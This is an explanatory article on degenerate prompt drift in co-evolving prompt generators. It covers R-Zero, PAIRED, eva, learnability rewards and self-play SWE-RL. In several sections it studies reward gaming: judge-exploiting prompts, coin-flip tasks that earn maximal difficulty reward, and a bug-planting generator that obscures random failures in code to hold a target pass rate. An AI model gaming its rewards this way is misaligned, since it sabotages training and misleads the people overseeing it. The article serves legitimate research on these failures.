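# Degenerate prompt drift in co-evolving prompt generators

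## What is a co-evolving prompt generator, and how can its prompts go wrong?

A co-evolving prompt generator is a language model that writes training prompts for a second model and keeps learning as the second model improves. The two are used in post-training, the stage after a language model's initial training on a large body of text. In much of post-training, the model answers a prompt, something scores the answer, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. This uses up prompts, which usually come from people.

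Training can exhaust a collection of human-written prompts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a mathematics model, describes reinforcement learning on about 144,000 questions. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and university partners, came with 17,000 problems, each with a whole-number answer that a program could check. As training went on, the DAPO model solved a growing share of the problems on every attempt, and it could learn nothing more from those. People could write more problems, but this is slow and costs money, and each new problem needs a trustworthy answer. A model that writes prompts can provide an endless supply and match their difficulty to the learner's level.

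The generator writes the prompts, and some papers call it the challenger, proposer, questioner or conjecturer. The responder answers the prompts and is the model that training is meant to improve. Most papers call it the solver.

### One round of the loop

A round is one cycle of updating the generator and then the responder:

1. The generator writes a batch of prompts.
2. The responder samples several answers to each prompt.
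3. A judge scores the answers. The share it marks correct is the prompt's pass rate.
4. The generator's weights change so that prompts with a higher reward become more likely. The reward usually depends on the pass rate and favours prompts that the responder gets right only some of the time.
5. The responder trains on generated prompts, with the judge's scores as its reward.

The choice of judge matters a lot, and the most dependable kind is a checker, which tests correctness mechanically. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the generator states theorems in Lean, a formal proof language, and the Lean compiler accepts or rejects each proof. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) surveys other arrangements: Absolute Zero runs generated programs, SPICE takes questions and reference answers from documents, and R-Few draws on labelled human examples.

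When none of these is available, a method can use voting. The responder answers the same question several times, and training treats its most common answer, called a pseudo-label, as correct. The share of samples that match the pseudo-label is the agreement rate. It replaces the pass rate but measures only consistency, so it can be high even when the pseudo-label is wrong.

A request for a letter of condolence has no single answer to vote on, so preference training uses a reward model, trained on human preferences to give any response a numerical score. Language Self-Play, a method from 2025, uses a reward model in the co-evolving loop. Most other experiments with this loop use mathematics or code.

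### Why equal scores teach nothing

Most of these systems update both roles with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The model samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, the judge gives each answer a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm compares that reward with the group's own average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average of the group's $G$ rewards, $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation, and $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. Answers with above-average rewards become more likely, and those with below-average rewards become less likely. If two of five answers are right, the right ones get an advantage of about +1.22 and the wrong ones about −0.82. If all five are right, or all five wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

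Uniform groups are common. When the responder has probability $p$ of answering correctly, a group of $G$ samples is uniform with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With five samples, that is about 6% at $p = 0.5$ and 59% at $p = 0.9$. *DAPO* keeps sampling until the batch holds only prompts with mixed results. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) traces the problem to subtracting the group mean, since a fixed +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one would keep a signal even in uniform groups. Under standard GRPO, though, the generator has to find prompts on which the responder's results vary.

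The generator learns by the same calculation, but its outputs are prompts. It becomes more likely to produce a prompt when that prompt's reward is above the average for its group.

### R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built *R-Zero*, a loop with no human prompts and no checker, and much of the later work uses it as a baseline. The generator and the solver start as copies of one base model. The generator has a fixed instruction to invent a competition mathematics problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve.

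While the generator trains, the responder stays frozen and answers each new question ten times. Write $\hat{p}$ for the agreement rate, $B$ for the number of questions in the batch and $|C|$ for the number in the same cluster as this one. The question's reward is

$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \frac{|C|}{B}\right)$$

The middle part is highest when the agreement rate is one half. Five matching answers out of ten give 1, three or seven give 0.6, and ten give 0. The last part is a repetition penalty, for which R-Zero clusters questions by BLEU, a measure of word overlap from machine translation, and subtracts each cluster's share of the batch from the reward of every question in it. Twenty-five near-copies in a batch of 100 would lose 0.25 each. Output without the required question tags gets a reward of zero.

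After five update steps, the generator freezes and writes 8,000 candidate questions. The responder again answers each one ten times, and a question enters the training pool only if between three and seven answers match the most common one. Huang and colleagues intend this filter, a type of data gate, to remove questions that are too easy, too hard or ambiguous. They reason that badly posed questions tend to produce scattered answers. The responder then trains for 15 steps, with a reward of 1 for matching the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. The next round starts with the new versions of both models, and no round uses independently verified answers.

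For a while this works. On Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, Huang and colleagues report these averages over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Round | Mathematics average | Pseudo-labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.58 | – |
| 1 | 48.06 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.07 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.52 | 42.2% |

Most of the gain came in round one, and part of it didn't require a trained generator, since the responder reached 44.36 with questions from the untrained base model. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 49.18 to 54.69 in three rounds, and two models of the Llama family gained between 2 and 3 points. The 4-billion model also improved on general reasoning, from 26.34 to 31.15, although its questions were all mathematical.

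In a one-round comparison, removing either safeguard lowered scores. Removing the repetition penalty lowered the mathematics average from 48.06 to 45.76. Removing the filter lowered that average by less than a point, but the general-reasoning average fell from 30.41 to 24.26, which is below the base model's.

Performance then declined in round four. Smaller models began to decline sooner, and a 0.6-billion-parameter version peaked after a single round. Huang and colleagues doubt that falling label accuracy fully explains the decline, because the smallest model began to decline while 70.6% of its labels were right, whereas the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until accuracy was down to 48.8%. They suggest that training on self-generated data may also narrow a model's output or amplify its biases.

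The accuracy figures are approximate in any case, since the reference answers for the table came from another model, Google's Gemini. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, on a separate sample, accuracy in the first three rounds was 79%, 69% and 63%. Accuracy falls in both series, but neither separates wrong answers to good questions from answers to unanswerable ones. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) later found in *Questioning the Questions* that invalid questions multiplied from round to round. After ten rounds, their R-Zero responder scored 11.57 points below its base model.

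### Five kinds of bad prompt

An unanswerable prompt does not determine a single answer. For example, "A rectangle has a perimeter of 20 cm. What is its area?" is missing a side length. R-Zero can still give such a question the full difficulty reward. If half the sampled answers are 25, the area when the rectangle is a square, and the rest are scattered, the agreement rate is exactly one half and the question gets the full reward.

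A trivial prompt asks for something that the responder already does reliably, such as "Maya has 7 pens and buys 5 more. How many pens does she have?" Every sampled answer is correct, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. R-Zero gives this question no reward, but the same sum inside a long and confusing story might cause enough wrong answers to earn some.

Repetition is visible only across a batch of prompts. "Find the remainder when $3^{47}$ is divided by 11" is a reasonable exercise on its own, but not when a hundred other prompts differ from it only in their numbers. Diversity collapse occurs when a generator's output narrows to a few such types. Rewording can hide this. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes generators whose prompts look varied enough to satisfy a diversity constraint, while the responder's training concentrates on a few recurring patterns.

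Off-distribution prompts are unlike anything people ask. An example is "Write 60 in base 7, reverse the digits, convert back to base 10, subtract the number of letters in 'sixty', and give the result in Roman numerals." This prompt has exactly one answer (CXCIX) and may well be moderately difficult, but it is unclear whether practice on a thousand like it helps with the questions users ask.

Finally, a judge-exploiting prompt earns its reward because the judge makes mistakes on it. If a reward model overrates tidy, confident prose, "Give five well-organised reasons why moonlight makes hair grow faster" will draw high scores for fluent nonsense, and a generator whose reward rises with those scores will write more prompts like it. The categories overlap, since the rectangle question is unanswerable and also exploits any judge that mistakes agreement for correctness.

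R-Zero guards against some of the failures on this list better than others. The reward and the filter keep out obviously trivial questions. The penalty catches repetition only when the questions are worded similarly, and the filter catches unanswerable questions only when the answers to them vary widely. R-Zero has no part that keeps the questions close to what people ask or checks whether the vote is correct.

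### How the loop compounds the damage

A bad prompt does limited harm in a fixed dataset, because training on it doesn't change the other prompts. In a co-evolving loop, it can also affect which prompts are generated next. Suppose the rectangle question passes the filter with the pseudo-label 25. Training on it makes the responder more likely to answer "25", and perhaps more likely to assume a square whenever side lengths are missing. In the next round, the generator's rewards depend on that responder's answers. Its answers to such rectangle questions now agree nine times in ten, so the difficulty reward for those questions drops from 1 to 0.2, and the highest rewards go to other underspecified questions that still produce split answers. The generator can therefore move from one kind of bad prompt to another without improving. This example is hypothetical, but the falling label accuracy in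 R-Zero is consistent with it. A sound checker prevents this particular failure, because a wrong answer then earns no reward.

The generator can be trained in the wrong direction even when the labels are correct. *DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) argues that this happens because the best difficulty for its questions changes as the responder learns, and illustrates the problem with a toy model. Each question has a difficulty $\tau$, the responder has an ability $\phi$, and the chance of success is a logistic function of $\phi - \tau$. The generator's reward peaks at a 50% chance of success, where difficulty equals ability. Suppose the responder's ability is 0 and the questions have difficulty 0.3. They are slightly too hard, so the generator's update moves towards easier ones. Meanwhile, training raises the responder's ability to 0.5. Questions at 0.3 are now too easy, so the generator has moved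 the wrong way. *DARC* proves that, for small generator updates, this reversal occurs whenever the responder's ability moves past the questions' original difficulty.

The proof shows that the reversal can happen, but there is less evidence about how often it happens in real systems. When Fan and colleagues reran R-Zero, the fourth generator's questions were easier than the third's for every responder, and the fifth's were harder again. Responders averaged about 44% on their own round's questions, with no trend towards 50%. In Huang and colleagues' earlier run, the second and third responders scored 51.5% and 50.5%, close to the target. The two groups used different models for reference answers, which may explain part of the gap.

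The responder can also cut off the generator's reward. In the Lean experiments of Bailey and colleagues, one training algorithm made the responder's attempts nearly identical. Pass rates clustered at 0 and 1, where that system gives the generator no reward, and the generator stopped learning.

### Drift and useful change

A generator is supposed to move away from its first prompts. When Bailey and colleagues froze theirs, the responder soon mastered its problems, and the supply of useful ones shrank each round. In R-Zero, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 3.7 points higher after one round with a trained generator than with questions from an untrained one. Drift is therefore better defined by how the change affects the responder than by how far the prompts have moved. Change is useful when training on the new prompts makes the responder better on held-out human prompts, which people wrote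 and which are not used in training. It is drift when the generator's reward holds steady or rises but the responder does not improve on those held-out prompts.

The two can look alike from inside the training loop. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares R-Zero with its own method, R-Few, which shows the generator a handful of human questions and asks it for problems from any high-school or university subject, not only mathematics. Under both methods, the questions became harder for a fixed 8-billion-parameter model to answer. R-Few's questions stayed about the same length, while R-Zero's grew far longer. A score for the variety of word pairs in R-Zero's questions fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps, then recovered as the questions lengthened, because longer text contains more distinct word pairs.

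Yu and colleagues conclude that R-Zero's questions became harder mainly because they were longer, and that R-Few's came to require more reasoning. They infer this from curves that rise together, but comparing questions of equal length would give stronger evidence. In the final results, R-Few's 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 across nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero. However, R-Few's responder also trained on human examples, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to better questions.

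## Which rewards favour prompts that are neither impossible nor trivial?

The most direct way to get hard prompts is to reward the generator when the responder fails. If $p$ is the responder's pass rate on a prompt, the generator earns $1-p$. This reward is zero-sum, so the generator loses whatever the responder gains. It discourages trivial prompts, because the generator earns nothing for a prompt the responder always gets right.

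A reward that rises as the pass rate falls is highest for impossible prompts. "Find two even numbers that add up to 7" has a pass rate of zero for every responder, so it earns the maximum reward of 1. A difficult but solvable problem may also earn 1 at first, but its reward falls as the responder learns to solve it, while the impossible problem keeps earning 1 throughout training. A sound checker doesn't prevent this, because it correctly rejects every answer to the impossible problem.

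Researchers met this problem earlier in reinforcement learning for simulated agents, where the generator designs environments such as mazes. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe a zero-sum maze-builder that produces mazes with unreachable goals. They saw the same effect when the generator could apply forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. They raised the limit on those forces over 300 training iterations. Once the generator had its full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

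### PAIRED and minimax regret

Dennis and colleagues' remedy, PAIRED, adds a second agent, the antagonist, to show what is possible. The first agent, the protagonist, corresponds to the responder. Both attempt each maze several times, and the maze-builder's reward is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score. The builder is therefore rewarded only for mazes that the antagonist solves better than the protagonist. A maze now gives the builder no reward if its goal is unreachable, because both agents score zero, or if both agents solve it equally well.

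The scoring rule also favours the easier of these mazes. An agent that reaches the goal at step $M$, out of a maximum of $T$, scores $1 - 0.9M/T$. With a limit of 250 steps, the antagonist scores 0.91 on a maze that takes it 25 steps and 0.64 on one that takes it 100. If the protagonist fails both, the builder gets a higher reward for the shorter maze. The builder therefore does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve, and has to find a harder one once the protagonist learns to solve it.

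PAIRED's protagonists solved Labyrinth, a hand-designed test maze that none of the agents had seen in training, in 40% of trials. Agents from zero-sum training solved it in 10% of trials, and agents trained on random layouts never did. On another test maze, PAIRED's protagonists succeeded in 18% of trials, and the other two groups never succeeded.

PAIRED's reward is an estimate of regret, which is the best score achievable on a task minus the score that the agent now gets. If $U_x(\pi)$ is the average score of a policy $\pi$ (a way of choosing actions or answers) on task $x$, then

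$$\text{Regret}(x,\pi) = \max_{\pi'} U_x(\pi') - U_x(\pi)$$

A minimax-regret policy makes its largest regret over all tasks as small as possible, which differs from making its worst score as high as possible. Suppose one policy scores 0 on both of two tasks, while another scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second. The first policy has the better worst score, but its largest regret is 100, while the second policy's is 1. Dennis and colleagues prove that a minimax-regret policy succeeds at every solvable task, provided that some policy does so and that the scores for success and failure are far enough apart.

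PAIRED's protagonist provably ends up with a minimax-regret policy under two assumptions. The first is that training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where none of the three models could do better by changing alone, but multi-agent training may never reach one. The second is that the builder and the antagonist, acting together, have found the best possible reply to the protagonist. Without this second assumption, the proof shows only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every task, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

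The second assumption seems to matter in practice. Dennis and colleagues replaced the fixed antagonist with whichever agent in a group scored best on each maze, so the builder could no longer coordinate with a fixed antagonist. They estimated regret as the best agent's score minus the group's average. The resulting agents solved less complex mazes and transferred less well than PAIRED's, although they still beat agents from zero-sum training.

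Even with both assumptions, the guarantee applies to the end of training and doesn't identify which prompts the responder learns from fastest. For a solvable mathematics problem with right and wrong answers, the best achievable pass rate is 1, so regret is $1-p$, the same as the zero-sum reward. Regret removes the incentive for impossible prompts, but among solvable ones it is still highest where the responder always fails. The maze-builder had an incentive to choose easier tasks because the agents earned more for finishing quickly, but a right-or-wrong reward doesn't create that incentive.

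### eva: regret in preference training

PAIRED would take a lot of compute with language models, because it trains a second responder only to measure the first. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) introduces eva, a method from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago that needs no second responder. It applies regret to preference training, where a reward model scores open-ended answers.

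The objective has two levels. Write $\phi$ for the generator's parameters, $\theta$ for the responder's, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward model's score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$:

$$\phi^\star \in \arg\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\text{Regret}(x,\pi_{\theta^\star(\phi)})\big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta^\star(\phi) \in \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\phi,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

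In the second line, the responder learns to score well on the generator's prompts, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the model it started as. In the first line, the generator looks for prompts that leave a large regret even after the responder has trained on them. Ideally, the generator would aim at the prompts that people will send. Ye and colleagues assume that nobody knows that distribution in advance, and turn to worst-case regret instead. (Some of their equations subtract the best score from the current one, which reverses the sign, but the quantity they want to be large is still the best score minus the current one.)

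Nobody knows the best achievable score either, so eva estimates regret from the responder's own answers. One version of the estimate is the best sampled score minus the worst, and the other is the best minus the mean. Ye and colleagues use the first when they prepare a whole set of prompts between rounds, and the second when they update the prompts during training. In the first setting, each round has three steps before the responder trains:

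1. **Estimate.** The responder writes six answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. The gap between the best and worst scores is the prompt's weight.
2. **Sample.** The method draws a quarter of the prompts, with probabilities proportional to their weights.
3. **Evolve.** A language model rewrites each selected prompt, for example by adding a constraint, requiring more reasoning steps or moving to a related topic.

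The responder then trains on a mix of rewritten and original prompts, usually with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the best-scoring answer to each prompt more likely relative to the worst.

No step in eva trains the rewriting model. Ye and colleagues warn that following the gradient of regret directly could make training unstable, so eva's generator adapts only through the choice of prompts to rewrite. This is a looser form of co-evolution than in R-Zero, which updates the generator's weights.

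Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, and 10,000 prompts per round. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions with GPT-4 as the judge, one round of DPO on human prompts brought the win rate to 51.6%. A further round with eva raised it to 60.1%, and a further round on 10,000 new human prompts raised it to 59.8%. After a second further round of each, the figures were 62.0% and 61.2%. For the first eva round, Ye and colleagues also compared different ways of weighting the prompts:

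| Weight for choosing prompts to rewrite | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further round | 51.6 | 55.01 |
| Equal for all prompts | 57.5 | 53.43 |
| Variance of scores | 54.8 | 54.58 |
| Mean score | 58.5 | 55.01 |
| 1 ÷ mean score | 56.7 | 55.04 |
| 1 ÷ (best − worst) | 52.3 | 53.84 |
| Best − mean | 60.0 | 56.01 |
| Best − second best | 60.0 | 55.96 |
| Best − worst | 60.1 | 55.35 |

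The three regret-like weights did best on Arena-Hard, and inverting the gap between best and worst removed nearly all the gain. This supports the idea that some prompts are much more useful than others. However, equal weights produced 5.9 of the 8.5 points that eva gained, so regret accounts for only the other 2.6. That is not much larger than the standard error, which would be about 2.2 points for a win rate near 58% if each Arena-Hard question counted as an independent win or loss. The error may be smaller when models are compared on the same questions, but Ye and colleagues mention only one random seed.

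The poor result for variance is harder to explain. Ye and colleagues argue that variance misses the potential for improvement, because two sets of scores can have the same variance but different ranges. For example, three answers scoring 0 and three scoring 1 have the same variance as five scoring 0 and one scoring 1.34. The best-minus-mean gap is 0.5 in the first set and 1.12 in the second, so the gap gives more weight than variance does to a rare excellent answer, or to one that the reward model overrates.

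Yet the two measures can't differ much when both come from the same six scores, because the standard deviation must lie between 0.29 and 0.5 times the range. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it concentrates the sampling on fewer prompts. But concentration doesn't seem to explain the result, because always taking the prompts with the largest gaps scored 59.5%, close to eva's normal 60.1%. Repeated runs would be needed to show whether variance is really a worse signal.

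### Learnability

Variance matters because, for right-or-wrong answers, it is the same thing as learnability, a widely used alternative to regret. The formula is $p(1-p)$. It gives zero to prompts that the responder always fails or always solves, and peaks at 0.25 when the pass rate is one half. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, give three reasons for using it:

- The responder finds a correct answer with probability $p$ and has $1-p$ left to gain, so the product is a rough measure of expected improvement.
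- Earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues derived the formula in two simple learning settings, where choosing the task with the highest learnability gives the largest expected improvement at each step.
- The product is the variance of a right-or-wrong outcome, so it measures how inconsistent the responder is.

A short calculation shows why the training signal vanishes at both ends. Write the pass rate as a logistic function of a score $z$, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of this curve is

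$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

A small increase in $z$ therefore raises the pass rate most when $p$ is one half, and hardly at all when $p$ is near 0 or 1. GRPO divides the signal by the group's standard deviation, which is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in a large group, so the signal becomes proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ instead of $p(1-p)$. A prompt with a 10% pass rate then has 60% of the signal of a prompt with a 50% pass rate, compared with 36% without the division. The signal is still zero when $p$ is 0 or 1.

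Rutherford and colleagues examined whether methods said to maximise regret find such tasks. They studied two common regret estimates in simulated robot navigation. MaxMC is the best score the agent has achieved on a level minus the score predicted by the agent's learned value function. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which outcomes exceeded the value function's predictions.

The experiment used 2,500 levels, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that it often gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered. As a result, the agent spent much of its training on levels from which it could learn little.

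Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function causes the problem, since a robot that sees only part of its surroundings can't predict its score well. If it predicts 0.6 on every level, a level it always solves has a MaxMC score of $1-0.6=0.4$, and so does a level it has solved only once. A level it has never solved scores −0.6. The estimate therefore shows whether the robot has ever solved a level, but not how reliably it does so. eva's best-minus-mean estimate has the same form but replaces the predicted score with a measured average, so it may not fail in this way.

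Their own method, Sampling for Learnability, measures the success rate $p$ directly. By default, it tries the current agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest $p(1-p)$, and draws half of the training levels from that set. It did better than the regret-based methods in all four test domains, which covered robot navigation and grid worlds. In single-robot navigation, the advantage appeared on each agent's worst levels, while the averages over all levels were similar.

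Rutherford and colleagues also tested the zero-sum reward, which scores levels by $1-p$. It worked about as well as learnability when they allowed only solvable levels, but poorly when they removed that restriction, because it then favoured unsolvable levels. The zero-sum reward can therefore be a reasonable choice when there is a reliable test of solvability, but such a test is usually hard to get for language-model prompts.

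Rutherford and colleagues limit their claims to deterministic tasks with two outcomes. For continuous scores, they suggest using the variance of rewards over repeated attempts, which is close to the signal that did badly in eva's comparison. The two studies used different agents, tasks and training algorithms, so neither settles whether variance works for open-ended answers.

### "Some but not all"

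A simpler rule rewards the generator whenever the responder's results are mixed, regardless of how often it succeeds. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to train a single model that both writes and answers questions. For mathematics, the responder answers each question four times, and the generator earns 1 if some but not all of the answers match the most common one. It earns 0 if all four match, because the question counts as too easy, or if all four differ, because it counts as too hard.

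For programming problems, the generator also writes five unit tests, which check whether a program gives the expected output. The generator earns a reward of 1 if the responder's program passes some of the tests but not all. This reward measures partial success within one answer rather than a pass rate over several answers. The generator can also earn it with a faulty test, because a correct program may then pass only four of the five.

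Chen and colleagues decided against having the generator provide solutions to its mathematics questions. Both roles start from the same model, so the generator's solution is no more trustworthy than the responder's.

On models with 3 billion parameters, self-play raised accuracy from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication, from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations, and from 32.0% to 39.1% on a set of programming problems. When the generator was not trained, accuracy reached 93.4%, 56.3% and 34.3%, so training it added 1.4, 3.7 and 4.8 points. The 1.4-point difference is well within the variation between runs. Each result averages the best test scores from three runs of 100 training steps, which makes the absolute gains look larger than they would at a fixed stopping point.

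The questions became harder during training. Early in arithmetic training, the generator wrote $563 + 247 - 189$, and by step 20 it wrote $384 \div (52 \times 2) + 7^3 - 111$. The correct answer to the second is about 235.69, but in the sample that Chen and colleagues print, the responder rounds the quotient down to 3 and answers 235. If only two or three of the four answers had made this mistake, the generator would have earned its full reward and training would have reinforced the wrong answer. The rule rewards disagreement whether it comes from a useful challenge or from confusion about what the question means. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't check whether questions are reasonable or relevant.

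### The rewards compared

The next table compares the rewards for prompts with right-or-wrong answers and a sound checker. The two eva rows assume six answers per prompt, and the "some but not all" row assumes four. The figures in these three rows are averages over many repetitions, since the number of successes varies between batches of answers even at the same pass rate. R-Zero's difficulty reward is included for comparison, without its repetition penalty and with the pass rate in place of the agreement rate.

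| Reward | $p=0$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, $1-p$ | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| True regret, solvable prompt | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| True regret, unsolvable prompt | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| eva, best − mean | 0 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0 |
| eva, best − worst | 0 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Learnability, $p(1-p)$ | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
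| Some but not all | 0 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0 |
| R-Zero's difficulty reward | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

The shape of each row matters, but the scales aren't comparable between rows. GRPO, for example, compares each prompt's reward with the others in its group, so multiplying a whole row by a constant changes nothing.

Four of the rewards are symmetric around a pass rate of one half, so they score a prompt the responder usually fails as highly as one it usually solves. eva's best-minus-mean estimate favours harder prompts. With six answers, its average is highest at a pass rate of about 30%. With 50 answers, the peak moves to about 8%, because even a rare success is then likely to appear in the sample. As the number of answers grows, the estimate approaches the true regret, $1-p$, for every prompt the responder can ever solve.

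The expected value of the "some but not all" reward is the probability that a group of four answers contains both right and wrong ones. GRPO can learn only from such mixed groups, so this value matches how often the responder can learn from the prompt, if it trains with groups of the same size. None of the rewards depends on whether the responder improves after training on a prompt, so a generator can produce prompts that have the right pass rate but teach the responder nothing.

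### Prompts that the responder has never solved

When $p=0$, true regret is 1 for a solvable prompt and 0 for an unsolvable one, but the five rewards at the bottom of the table are 0 for both. These rewards rely on the responder's own answers, and a responder that always fails produces the same evidence in either case.

The problem begins before the pass rate reaches zero. If the responder solves a prompt 1% of the time, all six of its answers will be wrong about 94% of the time, and eva's best-minus-mean estimate of regret will then be zero. Averaged over many repetitions, the estimate is about 0.05, while the true regret is 0.99. A hundred answers would include at least one success about 63% of the time, but generating them would take nearly 17 times as much compute.

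Ignoring a prompt that the responder always fails is reasonable for the next update, because a group of identical failures gives GRPO no learning signal. But a prompt just beyond the responder's reach may become useful after some practice on easier ones. The reward gives the generator no incentive to write such a prompt, or to prefer it to nonsense, until training on other prompts happens to raise its pass rate above zero.

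A similar bias affects open-ended answers. Suppose a responder writes every letter of condolence from the same template and always scores 0.6, although a better letter would score 0.9. The true regret is 0.3, but the best, average and worst sampled scores are identical, so eva gives the prompt no weight. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that using the best sampled answer instead of the best possible one introduces a bias that depends on how far the responder is from the optimal policy. They expect the estimate to improve as training brings the responder closer to that policy. But if training only makes the responder's answers more alike, the estimate will fall towards zero while the true regret stays the same.

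PAIRED can avoid this problem because its antagonist may solve a task that the protagonist has never solved. This works only if the two agents have different abilities. Two copies of one language model would probably fail many of the same prompts, at least at first, and the difference between their scores on those prompts would again be zero.

PAIRED also needs a generator that produces some solvable tasks from the start. Dennis and colleagues tried a second maze-builder that went through the grid square by square and decided what to place in each. The longest routes its agents learned to solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the original design. Their explanation is that an untrained builder of this kind mostly produces impossible mazes, on which both agents score zero, so the builder gets no signal to lead it towards solvable ones.

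## How can a generator earn a difficulty reward without teaching the responder anything?

The simplest way for a generator to earn a difficulty reward without teaching the responder anything is to set a task whose checker accepts or rejects each answer at random, with equal probability. The responder then passes half the time, no matter what it writes or how long it trains.

Learnability gives this task the highest score there is. Let $s$ be the share of $G$ attempts that pass, and let the generator's reward be $s(1-s)$. If the true pass rate is $p$, then $s$ has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)/G$, so the expected reward is

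$$\mathbb{E}[s(1-s)] = p - \left(p^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{G}\right) = p(1-p)\left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right)$$

With eight attempts, the expected reward peaks at 0.219, when $p$ is one half. The generator earns that much for a problem at the edge of the responder's ability, but the reward falls as the responder learns to solve it. The expected reward for the coin-flip task stays at the peak in every round.

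The case for learnability depends on the pass rate rising as the responder improves, but on the coin-flip task it doesn't rise. The outcomes vary because the task is random, yet the task can get the same learnability score as one the responder is partway through learning. The responder still trains on the task, since a group of eight answers contains both passes and failures 99% of the time. GRPO reinforces whichever answers happened to pass. These updates cancel out on average, but each one adds noise to the responder's weights.

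True regret would give the coin-flip task no reward, because no policy can pass more than half the time, so the best achievable score equals the current one. Regret estimates based on sampled attempts reward it anyway. Under eva's best-minus-mean estimate, it scores as highly as any other prompt with a 50% pass rate. PAIRED's estimate is also high, because the antagonist's best of several attempts is usually a pass, while the protagonist's average is about one half.

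### A target pass rate

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, make a more general argument about generators that can write programs. In their system, one model with 32 billion parameters plays both roles inside real code repositories. As the generator, it plants a bug and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal it. As the responder, it sees what those tests required and tries to repair the code. The responder makes eight attempts at each bug, and $s$ is the share that pass every test. The generator's reward is

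$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails the validity checks} \\ -\alpha & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1-(1+\alpha)s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 0.8$. This seems to favour bugs that the responder almost never repairs. But a bug with a 1% pass rate goes unrepaired in all eight attempts 92% of the time, and the generator then loses 0.8. The expected reward for a valid bug is a polynomial of degree $G$ in the true pass rate, and it simplifies to

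$$R(p) = \sum_{k=0}^{G}\binom{G}{k}p^k(1-p)^{G-k}\,r(k/G) = 1-(1+\alpha)\left[p+(1-p)^G\right]$$

The expected reward has a single maximum at a pass rate between 0 and 1. Wei and colleagues put it at around 0.2, and setting the derivative to zero gives $p^* = 1-G^{-1/(G-1)}$, which is 0.26 for $G = 8$ attempts. The curve is fairly flat there, with an expected reward of 0.37 at a pass rate of 0.26 and 0.34 at 0.2. The best pass rate depends on the number of attempts but not on the size of the penalty $\alpha$, and with 64 attempts it would fall to about 0.06.

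So the generator earns the most reward by holding the pass rate at a particular value, regardless of how it does this. Wei and colleagues describe two ways to hold it there that would eventually stop the responder from learning.

### Random outcomes and tunnel vision

A generator that controls the tests can make the outcome random by writing a test that passes with whatever probability gives the highest reward. Requiring the same code to always get the same result doesn't prevent this, because the test can compute an arbitrary result from the exact text of the submitted code. If the original program must also pass, the test can be written to always accept it.

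Self-play SWE-RL blocks the most direct version by restoring the original test files before scoring a repair. But the generator can still edit the program, so it could insert a random failure there and make the surrounding code too obscure for the responder to find it. Wei and colleagues think this would be hard to rule out in theory for any generator that can write arbitrary programs.

They call this a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best for the generator whatever the responder does. They acknowledge that the term doesn't strictly fit the version with obscured code, where the responder could lower the generator's reward by damaging the program further but would gain nothing by doing so.

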